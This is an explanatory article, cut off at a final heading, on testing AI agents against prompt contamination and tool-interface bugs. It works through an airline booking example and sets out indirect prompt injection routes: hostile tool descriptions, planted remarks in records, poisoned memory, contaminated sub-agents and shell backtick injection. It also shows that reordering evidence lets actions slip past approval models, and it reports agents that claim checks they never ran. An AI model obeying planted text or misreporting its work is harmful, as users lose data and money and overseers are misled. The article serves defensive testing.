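# Why prompt contamination and tool-interface bugs make AI agents hard to test

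## How an agent uses tools and what can go wrong on the way

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools and read their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a file editor, or an airline's booking system. Two kinds of failure can occur when the model uses them. *Prompt contamination* is text in the model's input that steers the agent away from the user's task, whether an attacker planted it or it got there by accident. A *tool-interface bug* is a defect in a tool's description, in how software calls or executes the tool, or in how the result comes back. Both can produce the same visible mistake, and one can hide the other. For example, an agent that doesn't act on a planted instruction may have resisted it, or may never have received it because the tool carrying the text timed out.

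A language model by itself only produces text. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which announced connections between its chatbot and outside services, OpenAI noted that this text can contain useful instructions but another process has to carry them out. Developers now call that process the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which constructs the prompt, processes the model's answers, calls the tools and keeps track of state. The harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output.

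### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her flight to an earlier departure, but not before eight in the morning. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of standard test tasks for agents, simulates this kind of customer service. Its agent can read and change the company's records only through tools, and it has a written policy on what it may do. In this example, the customer's flight leaves on 5 June at 17:40, and the agent has three tools, `get_reservation`, `search_flights` and `change_flight`.

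The harness first builds the prompt. OpenAI's coding agent sends the model instructions, a list of tool definitions and a list of input items, with notes on the working environment placed before the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). For the airline, the prompt contains the policy, the descriptions of the three tools and the customer's request. Some harnesses also add material from earlier sessions. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) writes stored memory directly into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top.

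The model then outputs either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. In this case it outputs a request, a short piece of structured text with the tool name `get_reservation` and the customer's booking code. Nothing happens in the booking system until the harness parses this text, finds the tool and runs it with the given arguments. The harness then collects the result.

Next the harness appends the result to the context and queries the model again. In Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so each time the model receives the whole conversation plus the latest result. Now that the context includes the reservation, the model outputs a call to `search_flights`, then one to `change_flight` for the 9:15 departure. The loop stops when the model outputs no tool call, only a message such as "Your reservation has been updated."

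This customer's run takes three tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn, and the context has a maximum length. To stay within that limit, Codex *compacts* the conversation once it passes a set threshold, replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far.

A run's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that testing should start from this record because many failures show up nowhere else. A bad early step can cause a failure dozens of steps later.

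### From chatbot plugins to the Model Context Protocol

The ChatGPT plugins of March 2023 already had the main elements of tool use. A developer wrote a manifest file with one description for human users and another for the model, and ChatGPT put the documentation of every enabled plugin into the conversation's context. OpenAI expected open standards to follow. It reported that its red teamers, people hired or invited to attack a system before release, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform prompt injection.

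In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that caught on. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that every new data source needed its own custom connector, and that a shared protocol would replace them all. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since adopted MCP, as Li and Gao (2025) recount in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*.

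The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three parts. The *host* is the application the user works with, here the airline's chat service, and it contains the harness. A *server* is a program that offers tools, such as the one in front of the booking database. For each server, the host has a *client*, a connector that communicates only with that server. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see into another. This separates the programs but not their text, because the host gathers material from all its servers into one context.

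When the host asks a server for its tools, it gets back a list of descriptions. One for the airline might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Move a reservation to another flight",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": { "type": "string" },
      "flight_number": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string", "description": "Date of the new flight" }
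    },
    "required": ["reservation_id", "flight_number", "date"]
  }
}
```

Both the software and the model use the name and the argument format. The model relies on the plain-English sentences to select a tool and fill in the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, also allows a result format and *annotations*, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any tool call. The four hosts that Li and Gao examined require confirmation by default, but they also offer an automatic mode, and none independently checks the model's choice of tool and arguments.

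The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, its fifth release according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), changed how a server keeps track of a conversation. Previously, a client and a server opened with a handshake, and a session identifier could link later calls. The revision removes both, according to the Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), and every request now carries all the information the server needs to process it. If a server has to remember something between calls, it returns a *handle*, a short string that the model must pass back as an argument. If the airline's server holds a seat for ten minutes before the change goes through, the handle for that hold now appears in the conversation as ordinary text. The maintainers prefer this to state hidden in the connection because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to the next. They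 report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, so the revision affects many systems. Some older features will keep working for at least a year.

When a server has no login, a handle alone grants access, so anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can take it over. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns of this risk for handles in general, which is too broad. Servers that follow the specification's guidance check the caller's authorization on every call and treat the handle only as a name. A model can also miscopy a handle, and a compaction step can lose it.

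### Instructions and data in one stream

Software engineers normally keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no such partition. In the input format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the harness turns the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text (OpenAI, 2025). Special tokens mark where each message begins and identify its source. Tool descriptions appear as comments inside the developer's instructions, and a tool's result is another message, labelled with the tool's name.

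When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models are supposed to use the message labels to decide which to follow. The system message ranks first, then the developer message, the user message, the model's own output and, last, tool results. Training makes the models tend to follow this ranking, but no code enforces it. The ranking is also awkward for external tools, because their results rank lowest while their descriptions appear in the developer message, which ranks second.

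Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to an attack on the old telephone network, which carried commands and voices on the same channel, so a caller could whistle a command into the handset. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel. The essay also groups prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this comparison misleads people. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, so its instructions and data can't be separated this way, and David C doubts that anyone will ever close the gap completely. Training a model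 to favour instructions, or marking which passages are data, can lower the odds of a bad outcome, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two, so a tester has no guarantee to check against.

### Where contamination gets in

The reservation run offers at least four entrances.

The tool description is the earliest place where hostile text can enter, because it is in the context before the customer types anything. A hostile server could add to the description of `search_flights` that the agent must first send the passenger's details to some address. This sentence can affect the model even if it never calls that tool.

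Tool results are the easiest way for contamination to enter a prompt, because so many people can write text that ends up in them. For example, reservation records often have a free-text field for remarks. Someone could write there that the passenger is entitled to a free upgrade and that the agent should book it, and `get_reservation` would return the remark with the rest of the record. Deliberate contamination like this is called *prompt injection*. It is *indirect* when the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will pick it up. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview.

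If the agent saves the remark to memory as a fact about this passenger, a harness like the one in *Agents' Last Exam* will put it into the next session's system prompt, with no sign that it came from a comment box. Other agents are the fourth way for contamination to enter. In the same harness, the main agent starts and manages its helpers through the tool interface, so a helper that has read a contaminated page can pass the contamination to the main agent in what looks like a normal report.

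None of this requires an attacker. The remarks field might hold a human clerk's old note, "call passenger before any change", that was meant for a different trip. A search result might quote last year's fare rules. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim of giving the model everything useful for the task "and nothing irrelevant or misleading". When a harness falls short of that aim, accidental contamination gets through. The difference between planted and accidental text matters to testers because an attacker can rewrite planted text after each failed attempt, while accidental text doesn't adapt but can turn up in any run, including runs that nobody thought of as security tests.

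### Where the interface breaks

The same run can fail even when all the text is harmless. The model may write its tool call in a form the harness cannot parse, or the harness may wrap the conversation in the wrong markers. OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models will not work correctly outside their own format. Tool names can also clash. They should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a `search` tool, and the host must then keep them apart.

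Errors in a tool call's arguments can be harder to notice. The description of `change_flight` above asks for a date but doesn't specify a format. If the model writes 05/06 to mean 5 June, a server that expects American dates will book 6 May. If 6 May has already passed, the server can reject the date. Under the Model Context Protocol, it does this by returning a result with an error flag and a message such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", which the host should show to the model so that it can try again. Errors in the structure of the request, such as an unknown tool name, are reported separately, and the host may choose whether to show them to the model.

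Timeouts can also lead an agent to repeat an action that has already succeeded. Suppose the harness stops waiting for `change_flight` after thirty seconds, but the booking system finishes the change after forty. The model receives a timeout, repeats the call, and the customer pays for two changes. The specification advises hosts to set timeouts, but a timeout shows only that no answer came, not whether the work was done.

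A false success message is worse for a tester. The server returns a message that the reservation has been updated, with no error flag, although the write to the database failed. The agent has no sign of the failure, so it reports the update as successful, and every line of the trajectory looks right. This is a *silent error*, a wrong result with no crash, warning or error message.

Finally, if the search returned a very long list of flights, compaction may shorten the context by dropping the customer's condition about eight o'clock, and the agent then books the 6:30 flight. Someone who saw only the booking might suspect that the model made an error or that someone had planted an instruction to fill the early flight.

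The two categories overlap in one place, where a defective tool description misleads the model. For example, an out-of-date description of `change_flight` might list a refund of the fare difference, which the tool does not issue. That description is both an interface bug and accidental contamination. Real cases of every type appear in bug trackers and published attacks.

### Five words from software testing

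A *test* runs a system on a chosen task and checks whether it did what it should. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

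A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a run passed. For the airline tasks of τ-bench, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes them, the oracle compares the database's final state with a target state. This comparison would catch the false success message above, which an oracle that checked only for a polite confirmation would miss.

A *mock* is a stand-in for a real tool that lets testers rerun the flight change a thousand times without rebooking a real passenger. A mock for an agent has to imitate more than usual. Huo and colleagues want mocks to reproduce both the tool's behaviour and the effect of its description on the model.

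A *regression test* is a rerun after a change to check whether what used to work still does. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Changes can also come from outside the developer's control, since an MCP server can alter its list of tools at any time.

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. Engineers try to remove flakiness from ordinary software, but it is inherent in agents because the model's output varies from run to run. Huo and colleagues note that a developer looking at one failed run may be unable to tell whether it shows a real defect, an unlucky sample, a problem in the environment or some mixture of these.

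## Why a passed test says less about an agent than about ordinary software

When a function in ordinary software passes a test, it will normally pass again on the same input until someone changes the code. The tester usually knows the right answer in advance and can see which lines the test ran. Testers can rely on these things much less with an agent. The agent's output varies from run to run, many different outputs may be acceptable, and an attacker can write part of its input. An agent can also pass because a fault kept the difficult part of the test from happening, which is how tool-interface bugs and prompt contamination can each interfere with tests for the other.

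### Many different runs can be correct

The difficulty of judging whether an output is correct is called the *oracle problem*, and it is older than language models. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. A tester can look up that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

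Agents make this worse because one request can have many good outcomes. The airline's agent could look up the reservation first or search for flights first, and it could offer the 8:20 or the 9:15. Huo and colleagues call correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that it applies to a range of possible runs rather than to one expected output. The request can also be ambiguous. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) covers this problem alongside ambiguous outputs. A test that compares each run with one recorded example will fail good runs, and a looser test will pass some bad ones.

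One solution is to check only the final state, as τ-bench does. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also rewords requests, for instance replacing "tomorrow" with a date, and checks that the final state stays the same. This is a *metamorphic* test, which can expose a fault by comparing two related runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds pass-rate thresholds over 10 to 50 runs of a task and rules about the trajectory, such as never deleting a file before backing it up.

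These checks miss some failures. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists wrong tools, wrong parameters and irreversible side effects among the failures that grading the final answer misses. If the airline's agent emails a passenger's details to a stranger and then rebooks her correctly, the reservation still matches the target. The check is also software, with its own bugs. In the benchmark behind *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), for instance, the oracle computes the right answer by running reference actions on a database that can change.

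A language model can judge the run instead, but Mughal and Bilal point out that this describes how the verdict is reached without giving a reason to trust it. The judge may be applying the airline's written policy or only what it learned in training. So the oracle problem is severe for open-ended work such as giving advice, and much milder for a task that leaves a record in a database.

### How much luck a passing run can contain

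If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time therefore has about a 66% chance of getting through eight attempts without a failure (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). τ-bench introduced this probability as a measure for agents, called *pass^k*. A more lenient measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

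The shortcut pᵏ is inaccurate when p is an average over different tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on 500 coding tasks, ten times at each of two randomness settings, for 60,000 runs. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had that chance of success, the agent would solve a task in all five of five attempts 0.5% of the time, and in at least one of five 88% of the time. The measured figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. A team that wants to know how often an agent will fail a particular task has to repeat that task, because the suite's average may be too high or too low for it.

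Results varied even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model should always choose the most likely next token. Across all settings, the best and worst of ten runs by the same agent were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

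An agent can also pass every test run and still fail later. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says they should also ask how thorough the detection methods were. For an agent, detection depends on the oracle, since an unnoticed error counts as a clean run.

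Comparing two versions takes more runs still. Say a harness update may have lowered an agent's success rate from 95% to 92%. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a form of this calculation that tests only for a decline, which reduces the requirement to about 830 runs of each version. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 1,055 runs of each version would cost roughly $10,500 to $32,000. If those runs repeat the same fifty tasks, they provide little evidence of how the agent would perform on a different task.

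In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, the weaker of two agents came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible samples of three runs per agent. The study estimates that detecting the differences it observed would take about 20 to 66 runs of each agent, far more than most comparisons use.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*, to pass and fail for cases where the evidence could go either way. Against a required success rate of 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be 79%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the agent passes. Testers can avoid some runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping as soon as it is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

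### Nobody can say how much a test suite has covered

Programmers measure a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests run. They can also insert small faults on purpose and measure the share that the tests catch, called the *mutation score*. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to ten open-source agents. In harness code that depends on the model's output, the tests ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the inserted faults on average. Kimi Code had the highest coverage. Its tests ran 93% of those lines but still missed 29% of the faults.

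Even perfect scores would leave most of an agent's behaviour unmeasured, because that behaviour comes from the model rather than the harness code. `get_reservation` runs the same lines whether the remarks field contains "window seat" or a planted instruction, but the model may respond very differently. According to Huo and colleagues, no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs. Developers choose their own edge cases, sample past trajectories or set an acceptable failure rate.

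Researchers have proposed measures that fit agents better. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents, permitted and restricted tool connections, and hand-offs between agents that the tests have exercised. Bhardwaj's measure combines the shares of tools called, action sequences seen, states reached, extreme argument values tried and models tested. The share of tools called is easy to calculate, but a single trivial call is enough to count a tool as covered.

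Test coverage here is the share of an agent's possible action sequences that tests have produced, but the total number of sequences is unknown and may be infinite for an open-ended agent. Bhardwaj estimates the total with a method ecologists use to guess how many species live in a forest from how many they have seen only once or twice. If tests have produced 40 different sequences, 20 of them once and 5 of them twice, the estimated total is 40 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 80, and coverage is 50%. If one more run produces a new sequence, the estimate rises to about 85 and coverage falls to 48%, even though the team has done more testing. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen in finite test suites. A more serious problem is that the estimate extrapolates from the inputs the team has tried, and a new kind of planted text may lead to sequences that none of those inputs would produce.

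### An attacker picks the input

The statistics so far treat test runs as a sample of future runs. This is reasonable for accidental contamination, but an attacker doesn't pick texts at random. If 1% of a fixed set of known attacks succeed, that puts no upper limit on how often a new attack will succeed.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Some AI companies therefore report attack success rates for many attempts as well as for a single one.

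The attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to the same agent again will often produce the same result, so the formula overstates the danger, much as it predicted 88% for coding tasks where the real figure was 53%. An attacker who reads each response and rewrites the text can raise p over successive attempts, in which case the formula understates the danger. For this reason, Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, declines to call a model robust even though it followed none of 43 planted instructions, all of which were fixed in advance. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 7%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source as those 43.

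Attackers can also exploit details that testers leave to chance. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, used a benchmark that adds a hostile tool to an agent's two legitimate ones. For an agent built on the model Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average when the order of the tool list was random, and 48.2% of the time when the hostile tool came first. The higher figure is the relevant one if an attacker can influence that order.

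The same study reordered the evidence given to models that approve or block an agent's actions. Of the actions they did not allow under the standard order, six of the seven models tested allowed 71 to 86% under at least one random order. Whoever submits the request often controls the order, so a test that uses one fixed order or averages results over several will make these models look harder to get past than they are.

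### A broken tool can pass for a resistant agent

A planted instruction works only if the tool returns it, the harness puts it in the context, the model follows it, and the harness carries out the resulting call. A failure at any of these steps stops the attack, but it counts as resistance only if the model refused the instruction. A crash usually makes an ordinary test fail, and someone investigates. But an attack test passes when the attack fails, so a crash that stops the attack looks like a pass.

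Suppose the airline's testers plant an instruction in the remarks field and run the agent 1,000 times. In 300 runs `get_reservation` times out, so the instruction reaches the model in only 700, and the agent follows it in 35 of those. The testers report an attack success rate of 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%. But only the 700 runs tested the model's resistance, and the rate among them is 5%. In general, the reported rate is the share of runs in which the instruction reaches the model multiplied by the success rate in those runs, here 0.7 × 5%.

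If a programmer fixes the timeout, the reported rate rises to about 5% even though the model hasn't changed, so the repair appears to have made the agent less secure. A supposed defence that makes the tool fail more often would lower the reported rate. With 350 texts delivered, the testers would report 1.75% for an agent that is just as easy to fool. More runs would make the reported rate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

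The corrected figure also depends on the 300 lost runs resembling the other 700. Long remarks may both cause the timeouts and be more persuasive, which would put the true rate above 5%. If nothing is known about the lost runs, the rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%.

Bounite and Iklassov came across the extreme case by accident. The software for two models could not accept their benchmark's message format, and in four runs it rejected all 400 requests. The benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% each time because no attack had reached a model. A 0% rate looks suspicious, but a partial failure is harder to notice. When they tested a defence that adds delimiters to the prompt of another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the software rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 cases. The reported success rate was 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, so the defence appeared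 to do nothing. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence had raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Shaw found a similar fault in another benchmark. Its harness inserted the planted text only if a free-text field matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise carried on without warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent, but all 43 runs counted as attacks. These tests ran without errors but could not measure what they were meant to, which Shaw describes as a lack of *measurement validity*.

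Even without a bug, an agent may never reach the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested planted text at later and later points in a run. Each extra turn cut the odds of a successful attack to about a third of what they had been, largely because more tasks ended before the agent reached the text. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), 35 to 49% of tasks failed before the agent reached a point where it could do something unsafe, so the benchmark calculates its unsafe rates only from the runs that got that far.

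Sometimes the attack text reaches the agent, but the attack fails because the agent has stopped working. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiments, a defence that adds instructions to the prompt lowered attack success against Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points. But in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent made no tool call. The share of cases in which the agent called any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. Runs in which the agent still called tools did become safer, but most of the improvement came from runs in which it called none. Shaw classifies a model that cannot produce valid tool calls as "unmeasurable rather than secure".

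Masking works in the other direction as well, and each kind of failure can also imitate the other:

| Relation | What happens in the run | What the tester sees | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug hides contamination | `get_reservation` times out before returning a planted remark | The agent seems to resist the attack | Log the text that enters the context |
| A bug imitates contamination | Compaction drops the customer's eight o'clock condition | The agent books the 6:30, as if a planted text had told it to | Compare the context before and after compaction |
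| Contamination hides a bug | A planted remark stops the agent from calling `change_flight`, which misreads dates | The attack works, and the date bug stays out of sight | Rerun the task without the remark |
| Contamination imitates a bug | A planted remark tells the agent to report that the booking system is down | The system seems to have an outage | Check the booking system's own logs |

Software testers knew about masking long before AI agents. *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues, 2014) describes the problem in programs with many settings, where one failure can stop a test before it reaches the combinations of settings it was meant to cover. The paper's method looks for the likely cause of such a failure and generates new tests that avoid it.

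The basic remedy for agents is to record whether the planted content reached the model and to count a run as inconclusive if it didn't. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) kept such a record over 14,560 runs. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of them. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but no attack followed, and the assessment marks these runs for review instead of treating them as refusals.

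*GRAD* (2026) cautions that delivering a text to an agent doesn't make the text an effective attack, and one of its direct attacks failed in all 68 confirmation runs. A weak attack will fail even against a vulnerable agent, so testers also need to show that the same text works on some agent known to be vulnerable.

### What ordinary engineering already handles

A sceptical engineer could reply that none of this is new. A payment service spread over hundreds of machines is also non-deterministic. Messages arrive in different orders, machines fail halfway through a job, and nobody can list every state the system might reach. Engineers still test such systems by isolating components, repeating runs, applying statistics and breaking parts on purpose, as Netflix did with Chaos Monkey. On this view, agents seem hard to test mainly because people run them once, keep poor logs and skip the controls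 that other engineers routinely use.

Bounite and Iklassov's results support this view. They found that changing the Python *hash seed*, an arbitrary number unrelated to the agent, altered between 7 and 59 of an agent's 400 verdicts. They traced the effect to the order of the tool list and replaced that order with a random one that the tester draws and records. After that, changing the seed altered no verdicts for any of the seven agents. Averaging over several such orders also made small effects easier to detect. In simulations with one agent, comparing six runs on each side revealed an artificial three-point improvement every time, while comparing single runs revealed it 29.5% of the time.

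This reply answers the argument from chance, apart from the cost, and most of the masking argument. A tester can check the tool by itself, insert the planted text directly into the model's context, and then run the two together with a log of what arrived. The uncertainty about lost runs remains, but it shrinks as the tools get more reliable. The reply only half answers the oracle problem, because isolation and repetition help when there is a final state to inspect but do little when the agent produces advice.

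The reply does not solve the coverage problem. Engineers never test every state of a payment service either, but they can count the branches in its code and check which messages its written protocol allows, whereas a language model accepts any text. The reply also doesn't answer the argument about attackers. An attacker can study a system and choose the worst moment to strike, which Chaos Monkey doesn't do, and repeated runs only estimate the failure rate for inputs like those already tried. Ordinary software security deals with attackers partly by blocking their route into the system, which isn't possible while a model reads instructions and data in one stream.

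Fields that can tolerate very few failures don't rely on testing alone either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites American aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing through testing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, which the agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments did not do even at temperature zero.

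## What bug reports and surveys of tool servers show

Lost context and misread arguments also occur in released products, and users report many such failures in public bug trackers. Some come from the model or the harness alone. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *agent-reactive* bugs, which appear only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. Testing either part alone can easily miss these bugs.

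### 255 bugs among 32,373 reports

The researchers collected every issue (a report or request filed by a user) from four open-source projects up to April 2026. Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI are finished agents that people run from a command line. LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks that developers use to build their own agents.

The four trackers held 32,373 issues. Keyword filters kept 18,161 that reported bugs, then narrowed these to 11,288 in which the steps to reproduce the bug included a call to the model. The researchers dropped issues with too little discussion to analyse. A Codex or Gemini-CLI issue, for example, needed a linked code change or comments from at least three people besides its author. Two of the researchers sorted the remaining 3,037 issues by hand and found that 255 (8.4%) were agent-reactive bugs.

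| Symptom | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | Codex describes checks it made in a browser, but the harness has no record of the tool calls |
| Crash | 71 | A long Gemini-CLI session returns the same error to every further prompt |
| Error shown as output | 34 | CrewAI prints a raw Python error because the model left out an argument |
| Retry loop | 33 | Gemini-CLI keeps trying to replace a passage that isn't in the file |
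| Hang | 9 | Codex goes on waiting after a command has timed out |

Three triggers account for 178 of the 255 bugs. The model disregarded a task instruction in 67 cases, gave a tool argument an unexpected value in 62, and answered in a format the harness could not parse in 49. The other triggers include invented statements (20 cases), empty responses (12) and an overfull context (11).

When the model ignored an instruction, the error was silent in 54 of 67 cases, because the output was still well-formed text that the harness accepted. When the model supplied unexpected arguments, the symptoms varied by harness. LangChain usually passes on the Python error, and 11 of its 12 cases were crashes. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases were retry loops. The same kind of model mistake can therefore crash one agent and leave another retrying uselessly,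 so testing a model in one harness is a poor guide to how it will fail in another.

### Three reports in detail

In Codex issue 13491, a main agent was delegating work to sub-agents. It called the tool for starting a sub-agent with `fork_context=true`, which gives the sub-agent a copy of the main agent's conversation. The harness added a handoff message instructing the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. The sub-agent instead followed the copied conversation, took on the main agent's role and tried to start sub-agents itself.

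This is prompt contamination without an attacker. The instructions were legitimate in the main agent's conversation and became misleading only when they were copied to the sub-agent. A tester who gave the sub-agent its task without the copied history would not have reproduced the failure.

OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends sub-agents partly because they can keep output such as test logs out of the main conversation. It uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under such output. A user in the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* reports that one version of Codex copies the main conversation into each sub-agent by default, leaving out only items such as reasoning and tool-call records.

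In Codex issue 5957, an agent edited several files in a Java project. When the conversation grew too long, the harness compacted it into a summary that left out the edits. The agent then wrote a new plan and waited for the user, as if the job had just started. There was no error or warning, so the user had to compare the conversation with the files to discover what had happened. A short test would miss this bug because it would never trigger compaction.

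Another user describes a similar failure in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*. For more than three hours, Codex read files, compacted its context and read the same files again. Switching models during the session didn't help. The compaction may have been at fault, since each new model would have received the same shortened context. But a single forum post isn't enough to rule out other causes.

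In Gemini-CLI issue 3037, the model called the right tool with a valid argument, a message describing a code change. The message contained backticks, which programmers put around names in code. The harness passed the message through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The shell runs the text between backticks as a command and replaces it with the command's output. A message such as "Fix `parseDate` for leap years" would therefore lose the word `parseDate`, assuming no command has that name.

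A test oracle would catch this error if it read the saved message, but not if it checked only the model's tool call. The bug could also turn contamination into an attack. If the model copied text from a hostile web page into the message, and that text contained a working command between backticks, the shell would run it. The tool call would look harmless because the model would have called the tool only to save a message.

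### Why the counts give no failure rate

The 8.4% is a share of the bug reports that people discussed. Nobody knows how many runs the users of these four projects made, so the data can't show how often an agent fails. The trackers also go back to the start of each project, so the data includes reports about much older models. Closed products such as Claude Code are missing because researchers can't inspect their code and discussions in the same way.

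Silent errors are already the largest group, and they are probably undercounted because users can miss them more easily than crashes. If users reported every crash but only one silent error in ten, the 108 reports would represent 1,080 silent errors, compared with 71 crashes. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, as no one has measured the true rate. The discussion filter may add to the undercount, since other users are less likely to recognise and comment on a failure that gave them no warning either.

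A broader study, *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer silent errors. It classified 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Crashes made up 60.6% of the bugs on Stack Overflow and 47.0% of those on GitHub, while the "silent fail" category made up only 1.6% and 5.6%, respectively.

Part of the difference comes from definitions. Islam and colleagues count a complete but wrong answer as "incorrect output", while Chen and colleagues count it as a silent error if no warning came with it. The two categories together make up 18.2% on Stack Overflow and 20.5% on GitHub, still only about half of Chen and colleagues' 42%.

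The rest probably comes from where the reports were found. Developers often turn to Stack Overflow when they can't get their code to run, and version conflicts were among the most common causes there. Chen and colleagues excluded installation failures and kept only bugs that depend on the model's output. Even within their data, 56 of 82 Codex bugs were silent, while 37 of 47 LangChain bugs were crashes. Islam and colleagues could not determine the effect of 27% of the GitHub bugs.

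A bug's symptom may help developers find the faulty component. Endless loops, for instance, came from the agent's planning component in 66.7% of cases. But loops made up only 0.9% of the Stack Overflow bugs, so the 66.7% figure is based on about nine cases.

Bugs are also hard to diagnose from written reports. Islam and colleagues built an agent that labels each bug's type, cause and effect, and tested it on the Hugging Face posts. Its best version matched 39.4% of a human's labels when given only the original post, and 59.3% when also given the replies that the human had marked as solutions. The first description of a failure often lacks the information needed to identify its cause.

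### Model or harness

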